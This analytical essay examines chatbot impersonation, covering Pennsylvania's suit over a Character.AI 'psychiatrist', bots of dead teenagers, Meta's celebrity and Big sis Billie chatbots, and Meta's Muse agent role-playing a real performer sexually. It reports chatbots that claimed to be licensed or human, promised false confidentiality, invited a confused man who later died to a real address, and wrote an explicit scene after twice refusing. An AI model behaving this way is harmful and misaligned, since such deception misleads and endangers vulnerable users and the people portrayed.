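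A persona that is not modelled on a real person can still include part of someone's real identity. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's round-up of press coverage includes a headline from the television station WNEP, whose reporters said the bot had given them "the medical license number of an actual doctor". If so, a patient who looked up the number would have found a genuine licence.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026 and announced the suit on 5 May. Fortune (2026) reported that Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called it the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order to stop characters from posing as licensed professionals while the case continued.

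Pennsylvania's suit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. The state's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a valid licence to practise medicine or attempt to offer to do so, and a court can order them to stop without proof that anyone was injured. The Petrie-Flom Center essay *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen, explains that the law covers both practising medicine and claiming to be a doctor. The suit relies on Emilie's claims to be a doctor and does not allege that Emilie harmed anyone or gave bad medical advice, so the state can avoid the difficult question of when a conversation about sadness becomes treatment.

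The Consumer Federation of America (2026) says that in June 2025 it led a coalition that asked the Federal Trade Commission and every state's attorney general and mental health licensing board to investigate therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The coalition reported that characters had impersonated licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

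Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the notice mentioned Pennsylvania's action and listed conditions the states wanted any buyer to meet, including removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys.

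As of early December, Pennsylvania's suit appears to be unresolved. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but American law exempts many government actions to enforce regulations, so this one may be able to continue. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. An order against Character Technologies might have little practical effect if it did not also bind the new owner.

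### Can a disclaimer cancel a false claim?

Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and exist for role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The law firm Dechert summarises the argument this way: a user who has been told that a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. A spokesperson for Character Technologies said that "robust disclaimers" warn users against relying on characters for professional advice.

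The reply is partly convincing. An actor who plays a psychiatrist on television doesn't need a licence, and "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction. An improvising actor asked for a licence number would probably make one up. The investigator also asked one leading question after another, as someone testing the character would.

But the point about reliance is a weak answer to the charge. Pennsylvania's law forbids the offer itself and requires no proof of injury, so the state doesn't have to find a patient who believed Emilie. The company needs the stronger argument that Emilie never really offered medical services because the whole conversation was a performance. That argument depends partly on the wording of the disclaimers. A notice that a character is not a real person doesn't contradict a claim to be licensed, because a user could know that Emilie was software and still suppose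 that the state had approved it, especially after seeing a licence number.

A notice that everything a character says is made up would also cover its claim to hold a licence, so someone who read the notice, believed it and kept it in mind would not be deceived. But the notice is general and always there, while Emilie's claim was specific and answered a question the user had just asked. People who are certain they are playing a game have little reason to ask whether their doctor is licensed in their home state. Those who do ask may be unsure whether the notice applies, and a confident answer implies that it doesn't. The woman in the WhatsApp experiment gave up her suspicions after such an answer, but her chat had no disclaimer, so the experiment doesn't show how well a denial works when there is a warning on the screen.

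In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked characters on several companion apps whether they were human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes two Character.AI characters that said they were. One laughed and said time travel could make a person feel "a bit… otherworldly". The other, Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human, I assure you" and said he wanted better champagne. Wilde was a real person, but he died in 1900, so few users could think he was typing. Both claims are plainly part of a story, so they are weak evidence that Character.AI's users are being deceived.

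Answers on other apps were harder to read as fiction. A character on Nastia told Phillips that it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked what had made her wonder. A second character on the same app said it was "not quite human", and Pi, a chatbot from another company, truthfully said it was an AI. These few conversations can't show how often each answer occurs, but they do show that asking a chatbot is an unreliable way to check a disclaimer, since characters on a single app can give opposite answers.

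A disclaimer is most convincing when the false claim matters only within the story. Whether Wilde is human affects nothing outside the conversation, but a claimed licence in the user's home state could affect whether the user sees a real doctor. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a therapist character that falsely promised confidentiality, telling testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company kept the text of conversations, and under the terms of the sale, adult users' chat histories will pass to the new owner. Calling the therapist fictional doesn't make the promise harmless, because what a user told it could be true and private.

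The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists disclaimers "contradicted by a bot's actual behavior" among the likely targets of regulatory scrutiny. A bill that the New York Senate passed in May 2026 would go further and stop chatbot operators from escaping liability under it simply by telling users they are talking to a machine.

The easiest response for a company is to stop its characters from claiming to be licensed. The Petrie-Flom Center's essay predicts that providers will do this, now that a medical board has shown it is willing to sue. A victory for Pennsylvania might then have little effect on a character that asks about symptoms, suggests a diagnosis and recommends exercises without calling itself a doctor.

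## A chatbot of a murdered teenager

Character.AI's notice that its characters are fictional is meant for users, and it does nothing for someone whose name and face a stranger has used for a character, or for that person's family.

Jennifer Ann Crecente was an 18-year-old high-school senior in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend shot and killed her in 2006. Her father, Drew, founded a charity against teenage dating violence and kept a Google alert for mentions of her. On 2 October 2024 the alert led him to a Character.AI profile with her full name and yearbook photograph. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), the profile had a large button that visitors could click to chat with the bot.

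The profile described a "knowledgeable and friendly AI character" who worked as a video game journalist. In a first-person passage, "Jennifer" claimed to geek out on games and pop culture. None of this was true of her. Her uncle, Brian Crecente, founded the gaming site Kotaku, and her father thinks software may have written the biography and confused her with her uncle. Her father did not recognise the username of the account that made the character. Loh reported in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that a counter showed at least 69 chats.

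Drew Crecente used the company's support form to ask it to delete the character, keep its records of who had uploaded it, and stop anyone from making another with his daughter's name or likeness. An automated reply gave him a case number. His brother complained on X to almost 31,000 followers, and an hour and a half later the company replied there that it was deleting the character because it broke the impersonation policy. Drew Crecente had heard nothing more when Loh's article came out. He said he was angry on behalf of people who don't have "a brother who has a background as a journalist".

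Daily Dot (2024) quoted his letter to the company, in which he called commercial use of the character "patently offensive" and demanded a block on any re-creation. The company promised only to "examine whether further action is warranted" and said it already used blocklists against impersonation.

Character.ai's terms of service forbade users to impersonate people or entities, but the site openly hosted imitations of Elon Musk and the rapper Nicki Minaj. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to ban something and then allow it until someone it had hurt complained. The blocklists seem to have covered notorious names first, and nobody compiling such a list would think to include a Texan schoolgirl before her family complained. Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai allows users to simulate school shootings, Diddy parties*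 found no character called simply Adolf Hitler, but it did find an "Adolf_Hitler1488" whose replies the service filtered out almost entirely.

### Other people's children, and women already under attack

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. In March 2025, she found a character based on her son on the same platform. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that her lawyers then found several more with a simple search.

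These characters used his name and picture. One of their automated messages was "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". Whoever wrote it knew how he had died, whereas Jennifer's page gives no sign that its creator knew anything about her. The lawyers said that another feature, offered by one character, was calls in his voice. The company removed the characters and said it was constantly adding to its blocklist. Users were making hundreds of thousands of new characters a day, but the company had been a defendant in the case for five months and must have known the boy's name. The BBC had also found characters of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, in the autumn of 2024.

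Living people have been copied too. Newser's *Dad Discovers Murdered Daughter Is Now a Chatbot* relays WIRED magazine's finding that several personas on Character.AI copied people without their consent, and that some were "women already facing harassment online". A chatbot can also be used to harass them. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describes an affidavit that alleges years of harassment of one woman, including a sexual chatbot made in her likeness. The article also quotes the rules of Crushon.ai, a service that advertises sexual chat with "no restrictions" but bans real-life images, including those of people a user may know personally. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that 14 of 30 companion apps examined in a close review let users upload a real person's picture for their companion.

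### "Not quite impersonation"

Vincent Conitzer, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told Loh that Jennifer's character was "not quite impersonation", because it seemed plain to users that it was an AI model. Futurism also points out that nothing on the profile indicated that the girl in the photograph was a real person. A visitor who had never heard of Jennifer therefore could not have believed he was talking to her. He would have supposed that someone had made her up, which is the reverse of the deception in a romance scam, where the victim believes an invented person is real.

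That makes it a look-alike character, though an unusual one, since it had her full name and face but nothing else of hers. Conitzer said it wasn't a parody, and asked what rights people have to "our own style, mannerisms, and view of the world". His question applies better to the copies built from years of private messages, because this character had none of Jennifer's mannerisms. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected more faithful copies to do more damage to their targets' reputations. Jennifer's character was barely faithful to her, and her father said the inaccuracies were beside the point.

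A rule against deception would therefore not have addressed this case. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes such a rule, which OpenAI had in 2023. A chatbot simulating another person, except a historical public figure, needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". Labelling Jennifer's profile "simulated" would have met the requirement but given her father no reason to feel better.

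### Who was wronged?

The harm to the family is the easiest to establish. Drew Crecente told Loh he felt fury, confusion and disgust, and sorrow at having to face the trauma again. But distress can't be the whole of the wrong, because then the character would have been harmless until the alert arrived, and strangers could freely copy a murdered girl who had no surviving relatives. An accurate newspaper article about the killing might also hurt the family badly, and few people would let relatives forbid one. A reporter needs Jennifer's name to tell that story, whereas the character's creator could have used an invented name and face just as well for a chatbot about video games.

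Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the dead can be wronged, and so would disagree about whether Jennifer herself was. Some argue that a dead person no longer exists, so there is nobody left to harm. Others reply that people can be wronged by things they never learn of, such as a friend's slander, and that they care in life about what will happen after their death, which is why they make wills. The slander example doesn't quite settle the matter, because the victim is still alive while the friend is talking. In *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy*, Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026) leave the dispute open and assume that ethical norms govern how people treat the dead, whoever the duty is owed to, which is enough to condemn the chatbot of Jennifer.

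The usual legal categories fit this case poorly. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey group the possible harms of such copies under privacy, property, personal data and reputation in *Governing ghostbots*. But the character revealed no secrets about Jennifer, and calling her a video game journalist was not an insult. The photograph had already appeared in news reports of her death.

The chatbot did less harm to the public. People who used it presumably wanted to chat about games, and they could. For a few hours, a search for Jennifer's name could turn up a false biography. The greater public concern is that nearly everyone has a name and a photograph online, but very few people have both an alert to tell them of such a chatbot and a relative with a large following to draw attention to it.

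### Asking the dead

Jennifer died years before anyone could have asked her about chatbots. Tomasz Hollanek, co-author of the 2024 paper, told Polskie Radio (2025) that nobody can obtain consent from the dead, and that a chatbot may speak in their name without their approval. He and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish the "data donor", whose data is used to make the copy, from the "data recipient", who holds that data after the death, and the "service interactant", who talks to the copy. They want both the donor and the interactant to have consented. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), they hold that a maker should at least have permission from the next of kin if the dead person gave none.

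Permission from next of kin is a much weaker safeguard than consent the person gave while alive, because relatives may disagree or may want a version of the dead person that suits them. But it at least leaves the decision to people who knew the person. The creator of Jennifer's character had neither kind of permission and, as far as anyone knows, had no messages she had written.

A person can also arrange the copy in advance. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) contrasts chatbots that others assemble after a death with services such as HereAfter, an app that interviews its users to build a representation of them for later. Someone who sits for those interviews has agreed to the copy and supplied its contents. A ban meant to protect them would override their wishes, which is hard to defend unless the copy harms somebody else.

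*Chatbots of the dead*, by Amy Kurzweil and Story, makes the best argument for copies that relatives make without such instructions. It describes "Fredbot", a copy of Amy's grandfather Fredric, a conductor who escaped from Nazi-occupied Vienna and died in 1970. His son kept his letters, lectures and journals in storage for 50 years, then digitised them with Amy's help. Fredbot was "selective", replying only with sentences Fredric had written. It could quote him out of context but could not invent an opinion for him, as a generative chatbot can. Amy, who was born after his death, used it to hold a conversation with him.

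Kurzweil and Story argue that such a chatbot is a prop for the imagination, like an old letter or a photograph, and that it resembles an actor who has studied a part. The user knows it is a performance and helps to create it. Building one also forces a family to decide how to remember someone, because a man writes differently in job applications than in letters home. Nobody expects a widow to have her husband's written consent before she publishes a memoir of him, and a chatbot that stays within the family is much more private than a book.

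Grief therapists already use a similar exercise called the "empty chair", in which a patient speaks to the dead person as if they were in the room, then changes places and answers for them. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could give the answers instead, under a therapist's supervision. The replies would then no longer come from the patient's own memory, which could help or harm the patient. A chatbot copy of one woman's dead partner told her that he was "in hell", which she, a practising Christian, found highly distressing. Hatherley and colleagues do not think the technology is ready for clinical use, and say that nobody yet has the evidence to tell whether it helps. In *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025) argue that a chatbot can't continue the relationship but might support the bond that mourners still feel.

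### What a family's good intentions don't settle

The comparison with theatre would justify more than its defenders need. If chatbots are a kind of theatre, a stranger would seem free to make one of a murdered girl, just as a playwright can put her on stage without asking her father. Kurzweil and Story say that a chatbot is worth as much as the thought and effort its makers put into it, and Hatherley and colleagues defend creative liberties only in a private, supervised setting. Jennifer's character meets neither standard. But these standards concern care and audience, not kinship, so a brother who put a careless copy of his sister on a public platform would also fail them, and that seems right.

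Consent in life does not guarantee a fair portrayal either. The dead person may have left too little writing for an accurate copy, or a therapist may want an abusive father simulated without his abuse so that his son can practise forgiving him. Relatives cannot always spot errors. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) recounts an interview from a study at Fudan University in Shanghai, in which a woman showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother. The simulation replied that the woman had refused to wear her scarf that day and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the software had made it up, because only her late grandmother could have confirmed it.

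In *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, Hulick (2026) reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy in making such a chatbot feel real. If so, a mourner's satisfaction is poor evidence that the chatbot accurately represents the dead person. Satisfaction doesn't show that the mourner is safe, either. In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, Lindemann (2022) argues that bereaved users are likely to become dependent on their chatbots, which would leave them open to covert advertising by the companies that run them.

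None of these objections justifies treating Fredbot like the character Drew Crecente found, but a platform may have trouble telling the two apart. Mourners often use general companion services instead of specialist ones. In one interview study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, Replika, an app marketed as a caring companion, was one of the two most common choices for simulating a dead relative. Hatherley and colleagues also name Character.AI as a service suited to this. A grieving father and a stranger could fill in the same form with the same name and photograph. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask who they were and who else could open the chat.

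## Meta's unauthorised celebrity chatbots

Famous people are easier for a company to protect, since its staff can recognise a film star's name and face without asking who made the character. In July 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched AI Studio, a tool for building chatbot characters. Bradley tried it that week for *Meta's new AI chatbots are already getting weird — and horny* and found a character that claimed to be the YouTuber MrBeast and called itself "the real deal!" Meta removed it and said its rules did not allow users to create AIs of living public figures without their permission.

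Meta could also have stopped such characters before anyone talked to them. According to its *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), characters meant for the public were reviewed before they appeared, and later edits also needed approval. But in early 2025, NBC found AI Studio characters in the likeness of Taylor Swift and Justin Bieber. Futurism listed these among several violations of Meta's policies.

### What Reuters found

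Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, published in late August 2025, described dozens of chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. Users had built many of them. Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real performers, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of the performers. Meta had also let users publish chatbots of child celebrities, including a 16-year-old film actor.

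A product leader in Meta's generative AI division built at least three of the celebrity chatbots, including two of Swift labelled "parody". She also made one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. When the tester said he was single, a Swift chatbot asked, "Do you like blonde girls, Jeff?" and suggested writing a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". The employee's Swift chatbots also invited him to Swift's Nashville home and tour bus.

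Counters on the employee's chatbots showed more than 10 million interactions. That figure includes characters not based on celebrities, such as a dominatrix and "Brother's Hot Best Friend", and one user can account for many interactions, so it doesn't show how many people talked to her version of Swift. Meta said she had made the chatbots for product testing, but that doesn't explain why the public could use them. The company removed them soon after the reporters began trying them.

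Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that such chatbots could put performers in danger. Stars already have stalkers, and an obsessive fan might form a romantic attachment to a chatbot that looks and talks like a performer and claims to be her. The danger is more specific if the chatbot also invites the fan to her house.

### What the rules allowed

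Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company prohibited "direct impersonation" but accepted celebrity characters that it had labelled as parodies. Some of the chatbots had no such label. A year earlier, Meta had told Bradley that permission was required and had mentioned no exception for parody characters. Meta had either relaxed its rule or begun interpreting it more loosely.

Stone admitted that Meta's tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities. He attributed the pictures of women in lingerie to poor enforcement of rules that already forbade them. Shortly before the article appeared, Meta deleted about a dozen chatbots, some labelled as parody and some not, and Stone would not say why. If a parody label was enough to make a celebrity chatbot acceptable, Meta must have had another reason for deleting the labelled ones.

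His admissions, as Reuters reports them, covered the pictures but not the sexual conversation. Meta's internal guidelines made a similar distinction. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries Reuters' account of the guidelines, a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors what to accept when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

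These standards let Meta AI, the company's main assistant, write false material as long as it said the material was untrue, such as an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection. But no disclaimer would make sexualised pictures of Swift acceptable. The model was to refuse requests for nude pictures of her, and in response to one request for a topless picture it could show her holding "an enormous fish" instead.

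Whoever wrote that rule evidently understood that a disclaimer doesn't make a sexual picture less sexual. The same is true of a sexual conversation in Swift's name, but the published accounts of the document mention no similar rule for text.

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that the standards also placed no restrictions on chatbots telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them, and allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It kept the provisions that allowed chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults.

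### Celebrities who had agreed

Meta had also made chatbots with celebrities' permission. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced 28 characters, some of them "played by" famous people under other names. Tom Brady played Bru, who argued about sport, and Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". Meta compared the celebrities to actors in film roles, but Fortune (2023) warned that younger users might not distinguish the celebrity from the character. One celebrity reportedly received as much as $5 million for six hours' work, according to Futurism.

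Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady* that, by early October 2023, some characters were disparaging products and sponsors that the celebrities worked with in real life. Unlike actors, who can refuse to say a line, these celebrities could not approve each reply before a user read it.

Meta later bought the right to use celebrities' voices. eWeek reports that five celebrities had agreed by September 2024, including Judi Dench and Awkwafina. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that the deals were worth up to seven figures and that Meta had promised not to use the voices in sexually explicit conversations. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, the celebrities had agreed to the persona but excluded sex as a topic.

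The newspaper tested the promise over several months in hundreds of conversations, some from accounts presented as belonging to minors. Meta AI and many user-made characters entered sexual conversations with those accounts, and this also happened with the licensed voices. In one test, Meta AI used the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, which he had licensed, with a user who claimed to be 14. In another, it used his voice in a fictional scene in which Cena was arrested for a sexual offence and his career ended.

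Some chatbots also used the licensed voices to speak as characters the actors had played, such as Kristen Bell's Princess Anna from Disney's *Frozen*. Disney's rights in the character were separate from Bell's right to license her voice. Disney said it had never authorised Meta to put its characters in inappropriate scenarios and demanded that Meta stop.

Meta called the tests manipulative and the use they described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The testers were deliberately trying to make the chatbots misbehave, so their results can't show how often ordinary users had such conversations. But Meta had promised to prevent these conversations, and even a few show that it hadn't. In an internal note, an employee reported that the chatbots gave inappropriate replies within a few prompts, even to users who said they were 13, which contradicts the suggestion that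 the failures took hours of manipulation.

According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta loosened its rules after a hacking conference in 2023, where its chatbot proved harder to provoke than its rivals' but also duller. People familiar with the episode said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained of too much caution, and that Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would expose minors to sexual role-play and let adults use sexualised characters presented as minors. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

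In a May 2025 letter to Meta, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) described the personas of Bell, Dench and Cena as impersonating them. These three had licensed their voices, so their complaint would be that Meta had exceeded the agreement, whereas Swift had no agreement with Meta. A consent check when someone creates a character would have stopped the unauthorised Swift chatbots, but it would have allowed Cena's voice, because the problem there arose later, in conversation.

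### From Billie to Big sis Billie

A successor to Jenner's 2023 character led to the most serious case. Gizmodo reported that the original Billie had Jenner's face and an Instagram profile with a grey tag reading "AI managed by Meta". In the summer of 2024, Meta dropped the celebrities from these characters and gave their profiles AI-generated pictures. TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows* describes Bru's new picture as a man in a football jersey. Meta deleted the social media personas, but Horwitz reports that it kept a version called "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. This version had a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman but began conversations with the same words as the original.

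Meta told Horwitz that Big sis Billie was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. That seems right, since by 2025 the character was an invented woman who didn't impersonate a real person. She was more like the invented suitor in a romance scam than like the unauthorised Swift chatbots.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke in 2017 and, more recently, bouts of confusion. His family gave Reuters the roughly thousand-word transcript of his conversation with Big sis Billie. His first message was the letter T. He told the chatbot about his stroke and said he was confused, and it told him that its feelings went beyond "sisterly love". It proposed visiting him, and when he suggested going to see it instead, it said it could leave its door unlocked. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because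 of YOU!", then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

On the evening of 25 March 2025, he left to catch a train to the city. His wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of it, and his son had called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He fell near a university car park in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

The chat carried two AI labels. A notice at the top warned that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The other label was the letters "AI" in small type below the character's name. A blue tick, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the character's picture. The tick may have correctly shown that the profile belonged to Meta, but a confused man could easily take it as proof that the woman existed.

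His daughter argues that he would probably have given up the trip if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. The transcript supports her, since he asked for the address only after the chatbot had reassured him. Saying that the chatbot killed him would go too far, because his injuries came from a fall and someone without his confusion might never have believed in Billie or left the house. But his vulnerability doesn't excuse the design. Meta offered its chatbots to anyone aged 13 or over, so it had to expect that some users would be easily misled.

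A Reuters reporter found that Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates four months after the man's death, this time at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Billie is fictional, so a user who went there would not have found her, but a fan who accepted an invitation from one of the Swift chatbots might have tried to reach the singer's home.

### Were the Swift chatbots parody?

A parody imitates its subject to comment on it, usually by exaggeration. In a 1994 copyright case about 2 Live Crew's rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the United States Supreme Court reasoned that a parody has to borrow from the original because it mocks the original. A work that uses the same material to mock something else has less need to borrow it, so the borrowing requires some other justification. The case concerned a song, but one can also ask whether an imitation of a person's likeness comments on that person.

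Meta could cite the Swift chatbot's proposal to write "a love story" in its defence. Swift is famous for writing about romance, and "Love Story" is one of her best-known songs, so the line could pass for a joke about her. The chatbot's invitation to a single man to visit her tour bus is harder to read as a joke. Most of what Reuters quotes is ordinary flirting that would work as well from an invented singer, though fewer people would want to talk to one.

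Calling a chatbot a parody doesn't supply the commentary it lacks. Users can learn from the label that the character isn't Swift, but only if they notice it and the chatbot doesn't persuade them otherwise. Meta already had a stricter standard for fan and parody accounts, which, Bradley reports, must make clear that they neither represent a public figure nor have authority to speak for one. A chatbot that insists it is Swift fails that standard even if it is labelled a parody. A good parody may not need a label, because its exaggeration shows that it isn't the real person.

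Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who studies generative AI and intellectual property, doubted that the chatbots would qualify for the legal protection given to imitations. He told Reuters that California's right of publicity forbids taking someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, with exceptions for using it to create something entirely new. "That doesn't seem to be true here," he said, because the chatbots simply used the stars' images.

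California's Supreme Court applied a similar test in 2001 to T-shirts bearing a drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the likeness was raw material for a new work or the main substance of the product, and the artist lost even though he had drawn the picture himself. Meta could reply that a chatbot, unlike a T-shirt, writes new sentences in every conversation. That reply would be stronger if the new sentences made a point about Swift. If they only make the imitation more engaging, the user is still getting little besides Swift's likeness. Lemley's doubt, though expressed briefly to a reporter, seems well founded.

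### Leaving room for satire

The rule Meta described in 2024, which required permission from any living public figure a chatbot portrayed, would have excluded the Swift chatbots. It would also have let politicians forbid chatbots that made fun of them, as most people would, even though the powerful are often the most worth ridiculing.

Satire can also be sexual and cruel. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for *Hustler* magazine, which had printed a mock advertisement, labelled as a parody in small print, containing a crude sexual joke about the preacher Jerry Falwell. The Court held that Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress because readers could not reasonably have taken the advertisement as fact. A ban on all sexual content about public figures would therefore forbid some speech that American law protects.

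A chatbot parody can respond to its audience, which a printed parody can't. Suppose someone builds a chatbot of a senator that answers every question about a bill with slogans from the company that paid for the senator's campaign. Users could press it on any detail and get another slogan each time, so the evasions would become part of the joke. The creator would need to use the senator's name to make the point, and asking for permission would probably end the project.

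But the chatbot's lines aren't scripted, so it may drop the slogans and give plausible answers that the senator never gave. The British public found imitated *Question Time* answers more authentic than the real ones, which suggests that such answers could fool people, especially if someone shared a screenshot without the label. A satirical chatbot therefore has to keep its exaggeration obvious throughout the conversation and break character when a user sincerely asks whether it is real.

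Another difference is that the *Hustler* joke mocked Falwell in front of readers, whereas the chatbots offered Swift to the user as a romantic or sexual partner. A platform could allow jokes about a public figure's sex life and still refuse to let a chatbot play that person in a sexual encounter with the user. It would sometimes be hard to tell the two apart, but the invitation to the tour bus is a clear case of the second.

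### What Meta changed

After the Wall Street Journal's tests, Meta blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI for accounts registered to minors and sharply restricted explicit audio in the licensed voices. 404 Media reported that Instagram was also blocking minors from AI Studio. After Reuters published the leaked guidelines, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies not to sexualise children, and the US Senate opened an investigation. Meta then said it would temporarily limit teenagers to a select group of AI characters, according to PC Gamer. In October 2025, *Meta Adds Teen-Safety Controls Following “Flirty” AI Chatbot Scandal* (botbeat, 2025) described new parental controls and PG-13 content limits.

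Nearly all of these changes protect young users. The restriction on the licensed voices also helped the people being imitated, but only those who had contracts with Meta. Deleting the celebrity chatbots helped Swift and the others, but Meta did this only after journalists had found the bots. Adults could still use Meta's chatbots for romantic role-play. In November 2026, *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) reported that the company's Muse chatbot was playing real people in sexual conversations.

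## Meta's Muse and sexual role-play as a living performer

Muse is a personal AI agent that can hold a conversation and carry out tasks in its user's email, calendar and other accounts. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 for adults only. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a safeguard called Sentinel, which allows or blocks each action that Muse proposes, or asks the user to approve it. This helps prevent accidents such as deleted files, but a sexual conversation can take place without any action on files.

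### What Vanniall found

Vanniall is an adult performer in New York with more than 100,000 followers on Instagram. Some of her fans had told her they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots, and she wanted to know what those conversations were like. Cole reported on 12 November 2026 that Vanniall had opened Muse, posed as a fan who hoped to meet her at a convention, and asked it to play her.

Muse first summarised the public information it could find about her. The summary included her recent complaint to WIRED that Meta let its agent hold sexual conversations while restricting human performers for much less. It also mentioned her struggle to get deepfakes of herself taken down. The conversation therefore contained good evidence, before any role-play began, that she did not want machines making sexual versions of her.

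Muse agreed to play the performer at a friendly meeting but refused to portray her as someone who never said no. When the supposed fan cited her professional work as a guide to what she would accept, Muse refused again, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

That reasoning is sound. A performer agrees to a particular scene with a particular partner, and a stranger can't infer from that what she would accept in private. Even if the stranger guesses correctly, the performer hasn't given permission. The guess may well be wrong, as the answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins often were.

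Muse still wrote a "fictional" version of her, which Cole describes as indistinguishable from the real Vanniall. It then produced a sexually explicit scene set on the convention floor, in which the persona accepted every advance and encouraged the fan to go further.

Vanniall based the setting on a convention where a drunk fan had tried to pull her towards the bathrooms after she declined to go with him. He let go only when she mentioned calling security. She wanted to see whether Muse would stop a similar scene or tell the fan that he was behaving badly. Cole's *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* (2026) quotes her as saying "Women aren't like this, no one is like this" and reports her objection that the persona never suggested stopping or even moving somewhere else.

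Cole tried the same thing and got a similar result. Two testers looking for a failure can't show how often fans get such a scene, but Cole says it took only "light prompting". Muse later wrote that it had known the scene crossed a major line. That statement is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can give a plausible but false explanation of an earlier reply. The two refusals are better evidence that Muse had learned some rule against sexual role-play as a real person and then failed to apply it.

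### A "fictional" woman with the same traits

The second version of Vanniall was a look-alike character named "Vee", which hardly hid the performer's name. The fan had asked for Vanniall and was still getting her, so calling the character fictional changed nothing he cared about.

In a private chat, a better test of whether a character still depicts a real person is whether the user asked for that person and then received a character with her traits. The evidence for both was in Muse's conversation with the fan. Whether readers would recognise the person is a reasonable test for a published novel, since novelists who base a character on a former husband often change his job, looks and home town until strangers can't recognise him. That test works less well here because the only reader is the fan, who knows whom he asked for and would recognise Vanniall under almost any name.

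Other requests would be harder to judge. A user who asks for a red-haired performer from New York who is playful with her fans might have a particular woman in mind, or no one. Banning every resemblance would rule out much ordinary fiction, but users could easily get around a ban on full names alone.

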